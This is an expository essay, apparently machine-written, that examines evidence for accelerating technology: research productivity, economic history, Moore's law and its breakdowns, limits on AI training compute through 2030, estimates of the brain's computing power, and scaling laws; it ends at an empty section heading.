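A chart of a technology's progress leaves out how hard people worked for it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out to measure both. Their accounting rests on one equation:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers gives an estimate of the number of researchers. If that number rises while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity must have fallen.

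"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in several fields with the research behind it. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. Research on better corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009, with no matching rise in the growth of yields. In medicine, research productivity, measured by the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease. For the American economy as a whole, by the paper's estimate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

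The chip figures show how steady exponential growth can depend on ever greater research effort. Between 1971 and 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had frozen its workforce in 1971, and if the difficulty of each step depends only on the density already reached, chips would have kept improving, but the doubling time would have stretched from two years to about four by 1986 and six by 2001.

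Kurzweil's law also includes growing investment, which in his account makes growth faster than exponential. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, growth would slow without the extra investment.

The sharpest criticism is about how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the chip result assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number, the same data show research productivity rising about 64,000-fold. They also object that the definition changes from case to case. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life added, not percentage growth. By a logarithmic definition, which Guzey and colleagues consider more reasonable, productivity in medical research rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

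Bloom and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, writing that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That question is the one that matters here because the argument from accelerating technology is about exponential growth, so there is no need to settle whether ideas in the everyday sense are getting scarcer.

Another objection is that any single field slows down eventually, so evidence from chips or corn reveals little about technology in general. Bloom agrees, and says the real question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for the slowing ones. This is Kurzweil's succession of methods applied to a whole economy. The 13-year figure suggests that new fields have not been enough. But it relies on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital do not explain, and Guzey and colleagues call this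 a terrible measure of innovation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that the decline in research productivity is still in dispute, and that the alternative explanations have also drawn criticism.

### The long economic record

The best evidence for acceleration comes from economic history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer tried to explain why the world's population grew faster and faster for most of the past million years. He made two assumptions. More people have more ideas, so technology $A$ improves at a rate proportional to the population $P$. And before modern times, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer, so population rose in step with technology:

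$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cP, \qquad P = kA$$

Together these give

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = cP^2$$

which is hyperbolic growth, the same curve that von Foerster had fitted to world population. Kremer's model supplies a reason for it, in a loop from people to ideas to more people. The loop can survive some decline in research productivity. If ideas get harder to find as technology improves, the exponent drops below 2, but growth remains hyperbolic as long as it stays above 1.

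Kremer tested the idea that larger populations produce more ideas by comparing places that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If the idea is right, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the technological ranking followed size, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. The pattern fits, but there are only five cases, and these places also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

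The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, with no lasting acceleration. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour worked grew about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, 1.5% from then until 1995, about 3% over the next decade, and 1.5% again until 2019. From 2019 to 2025 it grew about 2% a year, faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the postwar decades.

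Nordmann doubts that such figures measure technology at all. He thinks the sharp rise in productivity since about 1750 reflects the spread of capitalism, with its new markets and finer division of labor. This is a fair warning against treating economic growth as a direct measure of invention. It also counts against Kurzweil, who cites economic growth as one of his examples of acceleration.

The record doesn't clearly support an S-curve either. Modis found that an S-curve fitted American economic output three times better than an exponential did, and forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Output has since grown by more than 2% a year on average, so the amount added each year has increased.

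Steady growth may be harder to keep up than it looks. A research effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, several times faster than the population, so rich countries have had to put a growing share of their people and money into research. If about 1% of workers do research today and the workforce stays the same size, at that rate everyone would be a researcher in less than ninety years. Growth should slow long before then, unless machines take over some of the research.

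## How far can trends in computing be extrapolated?

The amount of computation that a dollar buys has grown at a fairly steady rate for sixty years, and forecasters can reasonably extend that trend for another decade. The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster, mainly because companies spend more on it every year. That faster growth probably can't continue far beyond 2030 unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. People often use "Moore's law" to refer to both trends, along with two older ones that have slowed sharply.

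| Trend | Earlier doubling time | Latest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1 to 2 years | about 11 years, for a chip of fixed size |
| Clock speed of the fastest processors | about 2 years | nearly 30 years |
| Computation per dollar | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Computation used to train leading AI models | 6 months | 5 months |

### What is growing

Strictly, Moore's law concerns only transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time later lengthened to two years and people kept the name.

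TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is due to introduce its next major manufacturing process in 2028. According to SemiWiki, that process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area than the one TSMC introduced in late 2025. If density rises by only 7% in two years, inflation outweighs the gain and each transistor gets more expensive, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Designers have kept increasing the number of transistors per chip partly by joining pieces of silicon together. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece, while its 2024 successor has 208 billion on two.

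Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Intel's fastest chips went from 60 million steps a second (60 megahertz) in 1993 to 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in 2004, but had reached only 6.2 gigahertz by 2024. Overclock3D's *TSMC forecast major improvements in new technology roadmap* reports slightly better figures from TSMC itself, with speed at equal power rising 1.8-fold over about a decade of new processes, or 6% a year.

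Computation per dollar has done far better. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks computing, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. An analyst who stopped measuring in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that the trend was over.

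Longer records give the same average. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times as cost-effective. That is again an improvement of 49% a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put the rate at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. These figures are for buying chips, and Epoch AI's use theoretical peak performance. The hourly price of renting an AI chip, however, rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

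In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced computing performance back to calculation by hand. He estimated that performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Growth looks faster than exponential over such long periods. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant growth rate may be a good approximation only over fifty years or less.

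A single jump from slow to fast growth, when electronics replaced gears, would also look superexponential on a chart that covers both periods. Recent figures fit such a jump better than Kurzweil's ever-rising growth rate, because the doubling time is now 1.7 years, whereas he gave one year for 2001. He measured different machines, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of further acceleration.

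The fourth trend is the total computation, or "compute", used to train one leading AI model. Epoch AI estimates that this has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Meanwhile the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the yearly improvement in chips gives almost exactly the growth in compute:

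$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compare AI's doubling times with Moore's law and find that many are shorter. Moore's law describes improvements in chips, but about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, counted in doublings, comes from bigger budgets and only a quarter from better chips. A company can raise its budget much faster than engineers can improve a chip, but only while it can find the money.

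### The end of rising clock speeds

Clock speed is the best-known case of a computing trend that broke. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor $k$. Capacitance also falls by $k$, and the transistor can switch $k$ times as often, so its power changes by a factor of

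$$\frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{1}{k^2} \cdot k = \frac{1}{k^2}$$

The same area now holds $k^2$ times as many transistors, so the chip's total power stays the same.

This stopped working around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that a transistor needs a certain threshold voltage to switch on and leaks current even when it is off. Lowering the threshold makes the leak worse. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks and speeds up as before, each transistor uses as much power as before, but $k^2$ times as many fit in the same area. With a typical $k$ of 1.4, the heat from each square millimeter doubles every generation.

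Intel hoped to get its Pentium 4 design to about 10 gigahertz but gave up at 3.8. If clock speeds had kept doubling every two years, the fastest processors of 2024 would have run at nearly 4,000 gigahertz.

But transistors kept shrinking, so manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Graphics processors, which became the main AI chips, have thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. Adding processors speeds up only work that can be divided among them. If a tenth of a program has to run one step after another, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Training a neural network divides very well because it consists mostly of multiplications that don't depend on each other.

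Skeptics cite this case because a trend that had lasted three decades ended within a few years. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) argues that energy will end the era of "just make it bigger" in language models, just as heat ended the race for clock speed. Defenders of the trend cite the case because computers kept improving anyway. TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* attributes most of the gains since the 2000s to parallel work and better chip designs, and little to clock speed.

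The defenders' measure is more relevant to machine intelligence, as long as the work can be divided. But they have the benefit of hindsight. Someone forecasting "computer speed" in 2000 might well have chosen clock speed, and would have been wrong by a factor of hundreds.

A new method also does not always arrive in time. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost of a byte of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, has been flat for more than a decade. Newer processes make the memory cells smaller but no cheaper, because etching their deep, narrow capacitors costs so much. This is a difficulty even for Kurzweil's narrower law about information, because a fast processor has to wait if memory cannot supply it with data quickly enough.

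### Testing old forecasts

One way to test trend forecasting is to extend a trend using only data from before a past date, then compare the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using six formulas for how costs fall. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

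Moore's law and Wright's law did about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost is proportional to $x^{-w}$, where $x$ is total production, and $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, which is Moore's law. If production stopped growing so fast, Wright's law would predict that costs fall more slowly, while Moore's law would predict that they keep falling at the same rate. The data contain few such cases, so we can't tell from them what would happen to the price of computation if the AI boom ended. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two formulas usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using both doesn't protect against error.

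Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 25 times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this growth. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which falls by some average amount each year, plus or minus a shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year is not automatically made up later. If a forecaster estimates the average from the last $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the typical yearly shock squared, is

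$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ in the parentheses comes from future shocks. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the slope, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. Over more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for such runs fits well.

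The data on transistor prices cover 38 years, during which prices fell by an average of about 40% a year. With these figures, the corrected formula predicts a 148-fold fall over the next ten years, with a typical error of about threefold either way. Over twenty years, the typical error is sixfold. Because the price falls so fast, these errors change the date on which it reaches a given level by only 2.3 and 3.6 years, respectively.

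The test somewhat favored trend extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. In forecasts of more than about eleven years, progress was also slightly slower than the trend implied. These studies tested the cost of one unit of a technology, so they support extending the trend in computation per dollar but provide little evidence about training compute, which depends mostly on how much companies choose to spend.

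### Trends without a known cause

*Singularity Objections* (McCabe, 2008), a collection of complaints and replies, lists the bluntest objection first, that extending a graph doesn't prove anything. The objection reflects a reasonable worry that if nobody knows what keeps a line straight, nobody will notice when that cause stops operating. A chart of clock speeds showed little sign of trouble in 2003, but engineers tracking voltage and leakage had much better reason to expect it.

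McCabe replies that the case for AI does not depend on Kurzweil's graphs, because faster computers and better brain scans are likely to produce AI anyway. This reply is weak because the prediction of faster computers is itself extrapolated from the trend.

A stronger reply is that long-lived trends have outlasted many predictions of their end. Kurzweil himself expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Transistor counts are still rising years later, though each doubling takes ever more researchers. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All of the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. In another comparison, forecasts from experts and from trend formulas both underestimated how much the costs of six energy technologies would improve.

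Experts can be too hopeful as well. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low for decades, by a factor of about three. The record supports betting on the trend against a doubter who argues only that all trends end, but it is much less help against one who can name a particular limit and measure how far away it is, as engineers could with voltage. Several such limits are known for training compute.

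### How long can training compute keep growing?

If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises $4^5 = 1{,}024$-fold in five years, compared with $3^5 = 243$-fold at threefold a year. Epoch AI's interval for the current rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 1,024-fold and 7,776-fold over five years.

The gap in dates is smaller. Threefold annual growth reaches a 1,024-fold increase after 6.3 years, compared with five years for fourfold growth. But if budgets leveled off and only chips improved, at 1.49-fold a year, it would take more than seventeen years. Whether spending can keep growing therefore matters far more than whether the present rate is threefold or fourfold.

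In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run, in operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chip production | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 120 to 400,000 times |
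| Delays within the training process | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

The last constraint exists because each step of training must wait for the one before. Overall, Epoch AI judged that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, companies would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

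**Physics.** The ultimate limits on energy efficiency are much further away. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, chips could in principle become about 200,000 times more efficient. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.28-fold a year, that would take fifty years, though ordinary silicon may well reach its limits sooner. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) considers a scenario in which training compute grows 80,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. Efficiency would rise only about ninefold in that time, so the energy for a training run would have to rise almost 9,000-fold.

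**Data.** The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that text may already be running short for models trained with 2026 levels of compute, and will probably be very short by 2028 to 2030. Epoch AI's range is much higher because it also counts images, video and repeated use of the same text. Training on model-generated material could stretch the supply further, but nobody knows how far, so the date when data becomes the limit is the least certain of all.

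**Chips.** AI chips are already in short supply. The makers of the fast memory they need have sold almost everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the bottleneck to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*). The research firm Omdia also expects supply problems until at least 2027 (Cyprus Mail, *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says*, 2026). But an industry-wide shortage need not stop the largest training runs, because the richest companies can buy a bigger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip production is unlikely to hold those runs back before 2030 if investment continues. AI may also speed up chip design.

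**Electricity.** In 2024, power looked like the first limit. Training Llama 3.1 that year took 27 megawatts. A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. For comparison, the United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

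Supplying one company with 6 gigawatts is hard, but builders now finish gigawatt-scale data centers in about two years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Electricity therefore seems more likely to delay the growth of computing and make it more expensive than to impose a fixed limit on it before 2030.

**Time.** Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. Companies would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it, so a trillion-dollar computing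 cluster that the trend puts in 2030 would arrive around 2035. Spending shows little sign of such a slowdown so far. The estimate assumed growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but the company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

A data center that draws one gigawatt costs almost $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so 6 gigawatts would take about $240 billion of buildings and equipment. A few companies could probably raise that much, but it is harder to say whether spending could keep growing afterward. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total investment in AI chips and data centers at nearly $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

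OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to outgrow the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute, about 15% to 20% between them at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the world would have to more than double its AI investment every year. Even doubling it each year, from $1 trillion in 2027, would bring it to $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of world output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

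Growth in the supply of compute has slowed from its peak. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance. The largest training runs are growing twice as fast as this supply, so their share of it roughly doubles each year. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI compute today and both rates continued, the largest run would need all of it in less than seven years.

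Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will come. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that exponential growth will continue until 2030, barring a change in investors' mood, strict regulation or a supply bottleneck. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that it will slow a little earlier. Neither predicts that training compute will stop growing. Even if budgets stayed flat, companies could buy better chips for the same money each year, but another tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years instead of less than a year and a half.

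## Does more computing power make machines reason better?

Extra computing power has made machines much better at reasoning, but only once researchers had training methods that could use it. Better methods account for about half of the recent growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. Machines have improved most on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it is less clear how much extra computing power helps with other problems.

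### Counting the brain's operations

The first attempts to connect computing with intelligence asked how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. A human retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

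$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of that speed, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

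His estimate had also risen over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls putting it at $10^{12}$ in 1974. He raised it to $10^{13}$ in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons, and to $10^{14}$ when he scaled up by volume instead. In 1974 he thought an effort the size of the Apollo program could build the hardware in about ten years. By 1998 he expected the hardware to cost about $1,000 sometime in the 2020s.

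Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations a second, and in 2005 he used $10^{16}$. To date the singularity, he compared computers with all human brains combined. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs this calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. All human brains together perform about $10^{26}$ calculations a second. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy $10^{17}$ calculations a second in the early 2030s and $10^{26}$ by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars' worth of new computers, one year's production, would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he chose 2045.

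AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, given that Kurzweil expected new computers to match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s. The calculation also requires computing power per dollar to grow a billionfold, or double thirty times, in about fourteen years. At the past decade's pace of one doubling every 1.7 years, that would take about fifty years.

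Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and reviewed earlier estimates. Most of these estimates multiply the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often signals cross them, and range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. They differ mainly in the values used, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right. Estimates that count interactions between proteins reach $10^{21}$.

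Carlsmith thinks between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second would plausibly be enough to match the human brain, and $10^{15}$ would more likely than not be enough. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. Physics gives some support to that upper figure. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second, even if each erasure uses the minimum energy physically possible.

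The range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ is about 13 doublings wide, which is worth 23 years at 1.7 years per doubling.

By most of these figures, computers are now fast enough. An H100 chip does about $10^{15}$ operations a second. In 2025 a $550 graphics card did about $10^{14}$ at the low precision that neural networks use, so Moravec's date for cheap hardware was about right. But he also estimated that a brain's memory would take 100 terabytes, one byte for each synapse. That card has 12 gigabytes, about 8,000 times less.

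Speed and memory do not supply the software. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. From the count, a builder can learn how many bricks are enough for a new bridge, though fewer might do, but not how to build one. His figures also apply only to running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. Classifying a picture with an image-recognition network of the 2010s took about $10^{10}$ operations, while training the network took about $10^{19}$.

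### The complexity brake

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, thought that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a similar case against Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that running existing software faster is not enough. Someone has to write smarter software, which in their view first requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire. Allen and Greaves also expected a "complexity brake", meaning that progress slows as scientists get further into a natural system, because they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post,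 quotes both sides at length.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* describes three ways to produce the software for machine intelligence: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of them was likely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts comments that he gave too little evidence to support a date, because he didn't show well enough how fast brain science and AI were progressing or how far each had to go.

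In *Kurzweil responds*, his reply to Allen, Kurzweil (2011) defended the law of accelerating returns by comparing it with thermodynamics. The behavior of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison is loose because only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a gas has trillions of trillions of molecules.

Kurzweil's better argument was about the genome, which has to contain the brain's design. He estimated that the design takes up tens of millions of bytes, too few to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections separately. The connections must therefore come from a modest number of patterns repeated many times, and learning adds the remaining detail, as it can in a machine.

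This limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be hard to find. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Kurzweil cited yearly doublings in scanner resolution and database size as evidence that brain science was growing exponentially. But doubling the data doesn't double understanding, as the worm illustrates.

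So Allen was closer to the truth about brain science. But he also assumed that smarter software needs a theory of cognition first, and Moravec had already described a counterexample, in which extra computing power replaced some of the programmers' understanding. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers were about ten times faster, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of them soon learned everything that way.

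In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh adapted an idea of Vinge's, writing that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denied that processing power is "pixie dust". Neither remark rules out machines that surpass people, which Walsh expected within 30 or 40 years. He was arguing against runaway growth.

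Walsh's dog is a good argument against speed alone, since a faster dog has the same brain and the same experience. But developers can also use extra computing to build larger networks and train them on more data, which is closer to giving the dog a far larger brain and having it study millions of games. Walsh himself attributed the progress of neural networks up to then largely to those two changes.

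### Scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word) in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The prediction error is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right word.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows by many orders of magnitude. Researchers call the formulas for such curves scaling laws. A common form is

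$$L(C) = L_\infty + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute and $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what people write. Everything above that floor is reducible error.

Kaplan's exponent was about 0.05. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of 11%. Halving it takes

$$2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

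times the compute. The largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes more than eight years. Allen's brake has a rough equivalent here, since each further cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the one before.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, a level below which error cannot fall. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included one, and their figures imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the error above the floor. Ten times the compute would then cut that error by 30%, and halving it would take about ninety times as much, or less than three years of growth in compute.

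A large gain in reasoning can lower a model's average error only slightly, because most words in a text are either easy to guess or a matter of chance. Suppose that one word in a thousand depends on real reasoning, such as the answer to a long calculation, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The average error falls by $\ln 9 / 1000$, or 0.0022, which is about a tenth of a percent for a large model with an error of about 2.

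Long tasks magnify gains in reliability too. If a model fails at each step with probability $f$ and never recovers from a mistake, it completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-f)^n$. For a task of 300 steps, a failure rate of 1% per step gives a 5% chance of success, and a rate of 0.1% gives 74%. Someone who sees only whether each task succeeded will see the model go from nearly useless to fairly reliable.

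This also limits scaling laws, which predict the average error well but give almost no information about which abilities will improve, or when. Genewein and colleagues add that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

### Learning to reason in steps

A standard language model uses about the same amount of computing for every word, so if it has to answer at once, a hard question gets no more computing than an easy one. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can do more computing and use what it has already written. A thousand words of working give it about a thousand times as much computing before it answers.

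From 2024, developers began to train models to do this well, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common version, training then adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, each success counts as +1.7 and each failure as −0.6, so the reasoning in the successful attempts becomes more likely next time.

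In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training of this kind had raised a model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 16% to 71%. The model's written working also grew from hundreds of words to thousands, although the training did not reward length.

The method fails if all sixteen attempts are wrong, because every reward then equals the average and the model learns nothing. Walsh's dog, which never makes a legal move, would not improve. Models could learn to reason by this method because predicting text had already made them right some of the time.

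A trained model can also use extra computing power to attempt the same problem many times. If it solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. This helps only if someone or something can pick out the right attempt.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms. The last figure means that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. For recent models they also cite an estimate of sixfold. Because the factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

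| Source of growth | Share if algorithms improve threefold a year | Share if they improve sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware for the money | 17% | 13% |
| More spending on hardware | 38% | 29% |
| Better algorithms | 45% | 58% |

By this estimate, a forecaster who had followed only the improvement in chips would have missed more than four-fifths of the growth.

Data has no separate row because researchers' estimates usually count better training text and practice problems under algorithms, since they lower the computing needed for a given score. The amount of data matters separately. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, one part of the reducible error shrinks as the network gets larger and another shrinks as the training text gets longer. Their main model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion words and word pieces. By the formula, about a third of its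 reducible error came from the size of the network and two-thirds from the limited text, so even an infinitely large network trained on the same text would have removed only that third.

The shares in the table don't show what would happen if one factor stopped growing. Progress in software would probably slow if computing power stopped growing, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments that need it. Some algorithms also help only in large networks.

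### Linear or exponential gains?

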